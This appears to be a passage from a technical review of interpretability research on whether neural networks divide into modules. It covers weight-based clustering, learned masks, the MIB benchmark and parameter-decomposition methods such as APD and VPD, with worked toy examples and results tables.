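Modules would arguably also make a network much easier to read. Suppose a customer orders sculptures from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, they can number them, and "12" is a complete order. If there are too many to number, the customer has to describe the sculpture by the number of figures and each one's height and expression. Either way, the order works only if the customer and the artist always interpret it the same way. Two specialised parts of a network that depend on each other face a similar constraint, so training should produce a consistent format for the values that pass between them. The channel that carries these values is an *internal interface*.

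If interfaces exist, they are good places to look. Someone who has worked out an interface's format can read everything that passes through it, much as someone who learns a programming language can then read many programs. Edits there should also have few side effects, because the interface serves only to connect two parts of the network. The fifty numbers in Bushnaq's imaginary animal-drawing network would be such an interface.

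The argument assumes that trained networks contain specialised parts, that a limited channel connects them, and that the format stays the same across inputs. The work on word vectors gives some support for a stable format, since Llama2-7B could often repeat a word when researchers moved its vector into a new prompt. But several parts that read from the same source might each learn a different way of reading it, and the researcher would then have to work out many formats instead of one.

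### Grouping units by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for specialised parts of a network using only its weights. They treated each unit as a node and joined units in adjacent layers with edges, each weighted by the absolute value of the corresponding network weight. This graph ignores each connection's direction and sign, and each unit's bias. They then looked for groups of units with strong connections within the group and weak connections to the rest of the network.

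To score a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the total edge weights of the units in the group. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group.

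The four-bit network has 14 edges, all of weight 1. We can put $x_1$, $x_2$ and the units that compute $a$ in one group, and the remaining units, including the output, in another. Only the edge from $a$ to the output crosses between the groups, so the n-cut is $1/13 + 1/15$, or 0.14. Dividing the network between its two hidden layers cuts four edges and gives an n-cut of $4/20 + 4/8$, or 0.70. The first division is better, and it separates the two XOR calculations into groups that each span several layers. Its n-cut is still only 0.27 after we add the edge from $x_1$ to the output that removed the clean layer.

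A larger network has far too many divisions to check one by one, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and each unit's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every unit, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers.
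3. Use these $k$ numbers as the unit's coordinates, and group units that lie close together.

Any uneven set of weights will produce some clustering, so as a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer many times and clustered the shuffled networks. The table shows some of their networks, each divided into 12 groups. The first two classify handwritten digits. The second was trained with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, and with *pruning*, which here removed 90% of the weights. The other three are well-known networks that classify photographs.

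| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Weight leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Digits, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

All five networks are more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled versions, so training arranges the weights into groups. But the groups are still heavily connected to each other. In the ordinary digit network, 84% of a typical group's connection weight leads out of it, compared with about 92% if the division were arbitrary. Inception-V3 looks much more modular, but most of that modularity comes from how its designers wired it, since its shuffled versions score almost the same.

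The result also depends on the type of network and the number of groups. Most small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the researchers divided pruned networks trained on digits into two groups instead of 12, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

Two further experiments suggest that the clustering is related to what a network learns. Networks trained on random images with random labels became more clusterable only if they managed to memorise the labels. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version the digits were unrelated and the network had to add them modulo 10, so it could process each half separately. In the other, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for the unrelated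 digits but only 0.11 below for the matching ones. However, training on a mixture of two kinds of image didn't produce the increase in clustering that the researchers expected.

### Do the groups do anything?

A group of units with strong internal connections may still have no recognisable function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the units of each network in two ways, by their weights and by the correlations between their activations. They then tested the groups for two properties. A group is *important* if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and *coherent* if its units respond to related features of the input. They compared each group's results with those of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

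More groups than expected were unusually important, but the typical group was not. In one kind of network trained on small colour photographs, the groups that clustering found from the weights had an average importance score of 0.68, where 1 means no difference from random groups. A few of these groups mattered a lot, but many mattered less than random groups.

To test coherence, the researchers generated images that activated a whole group as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, these images activated real groups more strongly than random ones, which suggests that the units in a real group respond to related things. But the groups rarely corresponded to particular classes. Removing a group generally didn't reduce accuracy on some classes more selectively than removing random units did.

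Hod and colleagues present these tests as a way to select groups for closer study, because the tests don't identify what a group does or how groups work together. The researchers split each group by layer before testing it, because different layers tend to represent different things, so they never tested a group that spans several layers as a single unit.

### Wiring and information

A more basic objection is that connection weights don't measure how much information passes between units. The output of the four-bit network is $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. If we change the constant from −1 to −2, the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the input. But the weight graph ignores constants, so the clusters and the n-cut stay the same. Two strong connections can also cancel each other out, and a unit that never activates still counts towards the score.

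*Mutual information* measures how many bits you learn about one value from knowing another:

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}.$$

Suppose a unit responds only to whether the signal it receives is positive. The unit receives 1 bit if the signal is positive for half the inputs and 0.47 bits if it is positive for nine in ten, regardless of the size of the weight.

But mutual information can be high between units that don't affect each other. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate subnetworks. If many of the shadows belong to ducks, the two counts will share information even though neither subnetwork affects the other. The same happens in the four-bit network if we test only inputs whose second pair of bits repeats the first. Then $a$ and $b$ are always equal and share 1 bit, although no path leads from one to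 the other. Subtracting the information that both units share with the input doesn't help, because the input determines every value in the network, so nothing would be left even when one unit depends on another.

One proposed solution is to intervene. You set $B$ to values that it normally takes, with their normal frequencies but unrelated to the current input, and see how $C$ responds. If $P(c \mid do(b))$ is the probability of $c$ when you force $B$ to equal $b$, and $\tilde{P}(c)$ is the overall frequency of $c$ during these interventions, we can write the measure as

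$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid do(b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid do(b))}{\tilde{P}(c)}.$$

In the four-bit network, this gives the answers we want. It gives 0 bits from $a$ to $b$ whichever inputs we test. Over all sixteen inputs, it gives 0.31 bits from $a$ to the output, or 0 bits if we change the constant to −2.

The measure is only a first step towards a definition of modularity. A researcher could look for the division that the least information crosses, then compare that amount with the average over all divisions. A network of 100 units has about $6 \times 10^{29}$ divisions into two parts, so the researcher would have to sample them or use a faster approximation. Its proposers had tried the measure only on a simple thought experiment about coin tosses when they described it. They were also unsure which values to force on $B$, and whether modules should consist of units. If features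 share units through superposition, grouping directions in activation space may be better.

### Grouping units by behaviour

Another approach is to group units that do similar things. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares two kinds of similarity measure. Upstream measures count units as similar if they respond to the input in similar ways, for example if their activations rise and fall together. Downstream measures count units as similar if changing them has similar effects on the output, or if they interact in their effect on the network's error.

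Grouping units by their responses can give completely different results from grouping them by their effects, even in a tiny network. Suppose units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy an input $x_1$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ copy an unrelated input $x_2$. The network has two outputs, $h_1 + h_3$ and $h_2 + h_4$. Then $h_1$ belongs with $h_2$ if we group by responses, but with $h_3$ if we group by effects. We can't use the connections to choose between these groupings, because they form a ring of eight nodes that we can divide equally well in several places.

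To find groups, Lange and colleagues used the *Q score*, which measures how much more of the similarity lies within groups than you would expect by chance. If $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that is between members of group $c$, and $a_c$ is the share that involves its members, counting half of each pair's similarity towards each unit, then

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right).$$

With two equal groups and no similarity between them, $Q = 1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$. If all the units are in one group, $Q$ is 0.

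One study analysed 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, using four upstream and four downstream measures. Measures within each family usually agreed about which units belonged together, but the two families agreed little with each other, and training reduced the gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the upstream measures came to agree only through training.

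This is a problem for the argument from interfaces, in which a module is a part that takes in certain information and uses it for a certain job. Researchers should find such a part whether they group units by what they respond to or by what they affect, but in these networks the two groupings give different modules. The networks were very small, though, and Lange and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

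Lange and colleagues also found that a network can have a high $Q$ without being modular in the ordinary sense. Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to spread functions over many units and lower $Q$. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another, presumably so that the network could still work when some were off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan's networks more clusterable.

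### Training a network to come apart

If ordinary training doesn't produce separate modules, researchers can add separation to the training goal. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first measured how separate the parts of an ordinary network were. They divided the units on either side of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and calculated

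$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}.$$

A random division into $k$ clusters gives a $C$ of about $1/k$, and completely separate clusters give 1. In a network trained on small photographs, the best division they found into two clusters had $C = 0.6$, against 0.5 for a random one. They describe such clusters as highly enmeshed. This is consistent with what Filan and colleagues found, because a network can be reliably more clusterable than its shuffled versions and still have most of its connections running between clusters.

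Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to increase $C$ while still doing their task. They used arbitrary clusters, because these worked as well after training as natural ones. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly even with its clusters completely separated. So a network with separate parts can solve this task, but ordinary training doesn't usually produce such a network.

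Separating the network into clusters made its circuits smaller. The researchers pruned both versions of the photograph network, using an edge-removal method similar to ACDC, to find a circuit for each class. On average, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the separated one. The connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't account for the difference. The training must have changed how the rest of the network did the task.

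But the separated clusters were no more specialised than clusters in ordinary networks. In the photograph network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, neither the separated clusters nor the ordinary ones specialised in kinds of question, and the separated model performed worse. After similar training, GPT-2 had no single cluster that could produce the right answer on its own for 80% of the samples. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

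This means that a narrow channel is not enough for the argument from interfaces. Even if we force a network to pass little or nothing between two clusters, each cluster may still do a mixture of jobs that has no simple description. A researcher would have less to search through, but no better idea of what each part is for.

### Learned masks

To use a learned mask, the researcher first chooses a function, such as adding two numbers, and then looks for the weights that perform it, whereas clustering divides the network before the researcher works out what each part does. The mask multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, to keep or delete it, while the weights stay frozen. Training optimizes all these choices together, while ACDC tests edges one at a time.

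Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between 0 and 1 directly, because it relies on small changes. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, got around this as follows:

1. Give each weight a score $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and it starts at 0.9.
2. On each training step, add random noise to the score and calculate $s_i = \sigma((l_i + \text{noise})/\tau)$. A smaller $\tau$ pushes $s_i$ closer to 0 or 1.
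3. Run the network on the chosen task, keeping the weight if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and deleting it otherwise.
4. Calculate the gradient as though the mask had been $s_i$ instead of 0 or 1, and use it to adjust $l_i$.
5. Add a penalty for high scores, so that the mask drops weights that the task doesn't need.

The network always runs with a mask of zeros and ones because fractions would change the size of the weights. For example, a mask value of 0.5 would turn a weight of 2 into 1, and enough changes like this could make the network compute a different function.

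*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) describes *subnetwork probing*, which uses masks to test what a trained model represents. In the version in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), each on/off choice starts as a random value between 0 and 1. The value is rescaled to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then set to 0 if it is below 0 or to 1 if it is above 1. For example, 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. A middle value such as 0.5 stays between 0 and 1, so training can still adjust the mask through small changes. After training, a threshold turns every remaining fraction into 0 or 1.

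Csordás and colleagues used masks to test whether a network that must perform the same operation twice learns it once and reuses what it learned. They trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to take four numbers and output $a + b$ and $c + d$, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. They then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for $a + b$, and also tested the opposite mask, which deletes those weights and keeps the rest.

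| Network | Weights kept | $a + b$ correct | $c + d$ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | those for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all the others | 2% | 100% |

There are 100 possible answers, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. Deleting the weights for $a + b$ did little or no harm to performance on $c + d$, so both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights.

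In another experiment, networks learned to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, and the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest that routing different data to one shared part is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move the data and transform it.

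This result doesn't prove that networks never reuse their parts, because the separate inputs and outputs made sharing less likely from the start. But it gives less reason to expect that decoding one format will explain every place where a network does the same thing. For example, someone who worked out how this LSTM represents $a + b$ would have to work out separately how it represents $c + d$.

### Finding a function or creating one

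A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ possible masks, so one of them may do the task by accident. For example, if we delete the two weights that lead out of $x_2$ in the four-bit network, the unit for $a$ just holds $x_1$, and the output becomes $x_1 \text{ AND } b$. No unit in the full network computes this function, so the mask has created it by deleting part of a different one.

Golechha and colleagues describe work from 2020 that took a network with random weights and, without training them, found a subnetwork for each task that did it well. So a subnetwork's good performance on a task doesn't prove that the full network had learned it.

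As with alignment maps, untrained networks can serve as a control. According to *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, a good probe should have high accuracy on the trained model and low accuracy on models whose weights have been reset. The paper also compares probes by the number of bits needed to write them down. A mask needs one bit for each choice, so if several weights share a choice, the mask has fewer bits and less freedom to build something new. If a mask makes 1,000 choices and a conventional probe has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the mask takes 1,000 bits and the probe takes 32,000. If both were equally accurate, the mask's accuracy would be better evidence that the information was already in the trained model.

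Another control is to apply the opposite mask, which deletes the weights that the mask selected and so tests whether the full network needs them. The mask that created $x_1 \text{ AND } b$ would not show what a weight does in the original network. In the LSTM, deleting the weights for $a + b$ reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2%, so the network had been relying on them. In the feedforward network, accuracy fell only to 20%, which suggests that the remaining weights could still compute some of the sums. Csordás and colleagues point out that this control works only if the two functions use entirely separate weights, because deleting shared weights damages both.

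*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applies masks to an intermediate step instead of a complete task. The researcher proposes a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and trains a mask to find the weights that compute it, if any do. The researcher then tests whether the model's behaviour depends on those weights. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, the method found circuits for grammatical agreement between subject and verb, and between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to.

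With *circuit probing*, the researcher doesn't have to guess which layer holds the variable but still has to propose the variable itself, which becomes the output node. A network might get the right verb without computing that variable, and a failed search would then reveal little about what the network does instead.

### How the methods compare

Researchers usually test a new method on tasks they chose themselves, which makes methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a common benchmark with four tasks and five language models. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

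In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps more and more of them and measures how closely each resulting circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. A method scores well if even its small circuits reproduce that behaviour closely. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching and learned masks did best, so masks are competitive with gradient-based methods even when both have the same target.

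The variable track tests methods that rewrite a layer's activations as features and match one of those features to a variable. The benchmark changes that feature and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search did best on this track, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary units. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is trained on the variable, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without supervision.

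Researchers improved on these results later that year in a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches in the circuit track included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. This fits the earlier evidence that redundant routes can make a single search method keep different edges on different runs.

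In the variable track, nonlinear methods improved scores substantially, but the result is harder to interpret because Sutter's nonlinear maps also matched an algorithm to untrained models. The higher scores would be better evidence if the same methods did badly on untrained copies of the benchmark's models. Each entry in this track must also specify a location in the model, so this track, unlike the circuit track, still requires choosing a layer.

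## Can the weights be split into mechanisms that cross layers?

A mask either keeps a weight or deletes it, so it can't divide a weight between two functions that share it. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and doubles each of them. We can write its weight matrix as a sum of two others:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

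Suppose also that the two numbers are always either equal or opposite. For the input $(1, 1)$, the all-ones matrix gives the correct output, $(2, 2)$, and the other matrix gives $(0, 0)$, so we can remove the other matrix without changing the output. For $(1, -1)$, we can remove the all-ones matrix instead. A mask couldn't separate these cases, because each requires both 2s.

*Parameter decomposition* extends this idea to a whole network. It treats the weights of all layers together as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of *parameter components*, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A component can include weights from any layer, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which layer holds an intermediate result.

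Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that uses units scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. They expect one direction in the space of all weights to carry this fact. Removing the weights along that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

### Three losses

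Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), starts with a trained network whose weights are $\theta^*$ and trains components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ to meet three goals. The *faithfulness* loss makes them add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Bigl(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c} P_{c,i}\Bigr)^2.$$

The *minimality* loss makes a few components enough for each input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on input $x$, keeps the $k$ components with the largest effects, and runs the network with only their sum, $\kappa(x)$. If $f$ is the network's output and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, the loss is

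$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\bigl(f(x;\theta^*),\, f(x;\kappa(x))\bigr).$$

A single component equal to the whole network would satisfy both of these, so the *simplicity* loss penalises complicated components. A matrix's *rank* is the number of independent directions it can write to, and its *singular values* measure its strength along them. If $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$, the loss is

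$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c \text{ in use}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,$$

where $p$ is at most 1, which favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

Components can add up to the original weights without matching the mechanisms the network uses. Braun and colleagues imagine a set of small expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but unrelated to how the original does it. If the last component is whatever remains after subtracting all the experts from the original weights, the sum is exact, and one expert is enough for each input. To rule this out, they require that we can remove the unneeded components in any combination, or only partly, without changing the output. The set of experts fails this requirement because leaving in some of the unneeded ones would change the output. Checking every combination would take far too long, so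 APD relies on the gradient estimates instead.

How finely APD divides the network depends on how strongly the researcher weights simplicity. In the idealised version of the loss, each component in use adds $\log_2 C$ bits to identify it and $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank. Two rank-one components that the network always uses together take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits separately but only $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ as one component, so the method should merge them. If $\alpha$ is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if it is very large, every component has rank one.

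### Functions spread over two layers

To test APD on functions that cross layers, Braun and colleagues trained a network to take 100 numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each number $x_i$. The network had only 50 ReLU units, 25 in each of two MLPs that shared a residual stream. Each function therefore used several units in both layers, and each unit took part in several functions.

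APD started with 200 components, so that up to half could fall out of use. The trained components largely matched single functions and used roughly the same units in both layers as the original network did. When the researchers removed random halves of the components, the output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, and much more if those components were removed.

There were more errors than in a version of the task with all 50 units in one layer. More components carried out two functions, and some functions needed several components. Changing $k$, the average number of components used per input, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The researchers used 1.28. Lowering it to 1 left fewer functions divided between components, but more components that combined two functions. They also trained the components to reproduce the hidden units' activations,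 so the search did not depend on the output alone.

A harder test is a network that Braun and colleagues built by hand to compute four curves. Each curve uses ten units, typically scattered over two layers, and its value appears only at the output. The published decomposition mostly assigns one curve to each component, but the researchers say they chose it from many runs. Even in that run, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

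Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss may be partly to blame, because it measures rank separately in each layer. Suppose a function sends one input to 50 units, with a weight of 1 each. If all the units are in one layer, the weights form a matrix with a single singular value of $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.07. If half of the units move to another layer, there are two matrices, each with a singular value of 5. With $p = 0.9$, as in the 100-function experiments, the penalty rises from 5.8 to 8.5, even though the units still compute the same function. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD still slightly privileges layers, and that fixing this would require a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on them.

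### Random ablations

APD also took a lot of compute and was hard to tune. Each component is as large as the network, so 1,000 components of a million-weight network contain a billion numbers. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and gradient-based estimates of how much a component matters can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed the method to avoid all three problems.

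They split each weight matrix separately into *subcomponents* of rank one:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads its input along the direction $V_c^l$ and writes its output along $U_c^l$. Both matrices on the right of the doubling example have this form. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can separate functions that share units.

Instead of using gradients and a fixed $k$, the method trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance*, a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. It then runs the network with altered weights,

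$$W'^l(x) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top, \qquad m_c \text{ random between } g_c(x) \text{ and } 1,$$

and trains the output to match the original. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may be absent, complete or anything in between. A further penalty keeps the importances low, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if removing it does harm.

Ablating subcomponents by random amounts reveals dependencies that a single ablation can hide. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary. But if we multiply the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.2, they add $4.5 - 1 = 3.5$ instead of 0, so they count as important.

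On the small network that stores five features in two dimensions, APD's components were only about 0.9 times the correct length, while the new method's were within 1% of it. In the one-layer version of the 100-function task, APD had split the matrix that reads the hidden units into 100 pieces, roughly one for each function. The new method instead found 50 pieces that together act as a single component, which passes on the output of all the units. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$. Their own method also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function when they penalised importance too heavily, although this made the reconstruction worse.

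The method also handled the two-layer version and a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 units, where APD had struggled. But each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so training no longer produces components that cross layers. To get those, you have to group the subcomponents afterwards. This was easy in the toy models because the researchers knew which function each subcomponent served.

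### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

Random ablations rarely find the worst combination. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded each affect the output slightly, half by +1 and half by −1. If we multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 3 in size. If we keep all the positive ones and remove all the negative ones, the total is 50.

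*Adversarial parameter decomposition*, or VPD, searches for such combinations during training. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in the 2026 study that also raised the objection to attribution graphs. VPD keeps the random ablations and adds others found by gradient ascent, which adjusts the amounts $m_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances so that these ablations damage the output less. VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can combine unrelated computations.

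The method also keeps track of what the subcomponents leave out. For each matrix, the remainder is

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

Adding the remainder makes the sum exact. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the ablations can remove any part of it, and training also keeps it small.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text.

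The table shows how well different versions of the model predict new text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
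| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that VPD marks as important at each position reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but when the model runs on them alone, it predicts text only about as well as it did 8–12% of the way through training.

The adversarial test gave weaker results. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, although they don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable. The decomposition therefore only partly meets the aim of being able to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination.

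### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, which the test measures, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a general advantage. Its performance still depended less than the transcoders' on whether the test used the training objective.

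The methods differed more clearly in how they used extra capacity. A transcoder with a larger dictionary can keep dividing broad features into narrower ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. With VPD, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity rose eightfold. (The researchers counted use by a different rule here than for the 9,972 above.) If VPD split a subcomponent into several narrow versions, the ablations could switch on the supposedly unneeded ones and make the output too large. The stable count suggests that the number of subcomponents depends more on the model than on VPD's capacity, but they could still be the wrong subcomponents.

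### Computations shared by several attention heads

An attention layer's weight matrices contain the weights of all its heads, so one subcomponent can include weights from several heads. In the second of the four layers, which has six heads, Bushnaq and colleagues studied a subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix. The model needs these on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they direct attention to recent positions. One head does this most strongly, giving about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but most of the others do this too.

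Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. The heads seem to share a rule for which tokens to attend to but read different information from them, because the directions they read from overlap about as little as random ones would. The researchers describe this last pattern as weak.

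The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words, which is needed on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, nearby in some heads and much further back in others. A pair that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" is less spread out, working mainly in one head with a smaller contribution from a second.

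For behaviours shared across many heads, a circuit whose nodes are whole heads would split one computation into several pieces and mix each piece with whatever else that head does. Subcomponents avoid this within an attention layer. However, the query and key matrices still have separate subcomponents, so researchers have to look for the pairs that interact.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and trained new importances, requiring only a high probability for "her" at that position. With adversarial ablations, they needed 150 subcomponents. With neither random nor adversarial ablations, they needed only six.

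| Circuit | Everything else removed | Harmful ablations of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The values in the table are the probabilities of "her". The six subcomponents form two paths:

- Two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". Two in the last attention layer then carry the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last of these four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
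- Two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

Both paths are also prominent in the larger circuit, so the six subcomponents are not an artifact of the search. But with everything else removed, they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because nothing is left to promote other words. They are enough to produce "her" in isolation, but the larger circuit comes closer to showing what the model relies on when its other parts are present. Restoring some of those parts to the small circuit can make its prediction fail completely, and Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the research that selects subnetworks without adversarial ablations has the same problem. They explain only the main paths of their larger circuit, and it is incomplete, since harmful ablations still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

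For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", they found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt. These included the path for the verb but not the path for "female". When they ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents for "his", the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses the male pronoun by default.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

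If a subcomponent does one recognisable job, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of a text emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one to make the model complete emoticons with "o", the mouth of a surprised face. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of "o".

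The edit worked, but retraining did better when it had enough examples. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that adds a small trained matrix to a model's existing weights. They trained the LoRA versions to predict "o" while leaving other predictions alone. With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit between predicting "o" and disturbing predictions in nearby text, but a worse one across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it was better on both measures. The edit is therefore good evidence that the researchers understood what the subcomponent does, but it doesn't show that editing by hand is better than retraining. They call the investigation very preliminary and note that this was the first editing technique they tried.

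### How free of layers is the result?

The six main subcomponents for "her" lie in six different weight matrices, spread over three layers. VPD found them as six separate objects, which the researchers then joined into paths using an attribution graph for that one prompt. So each subcomponent VPD finds still belongs to a single layer, even though the method doesn't require anyone to choose a layer.

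Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to cluster subcomponents into full components, but they rarely used it because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without it. One of the few clusters they mention crosses layers, with one subcomponent from the second attention layer and two from the third. All three are in the matrices that determine what information an attention head passes on, and they matter mainly at opening angle brackets such as "<". They help carry forward information about the opening bracket when the model predicts the closing one.

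A model can need two subcomponents on the same inputs even if they don't work together. One might help close the bracket while the other helps recognise that the text is code. To treat a cluster as one mechanism, a researcher would also have to show that its members contribute to the same later step, for example by ablating them separately and together.

The importance penalty also still favors computations within a single layer. If a function needs one subcomponent in each of two layers, the penalty counts both, but only one if the same function fits into a single matrix. Clustering afterwards can't undo this, because the penalty has already influenced which subcomponents training finds.

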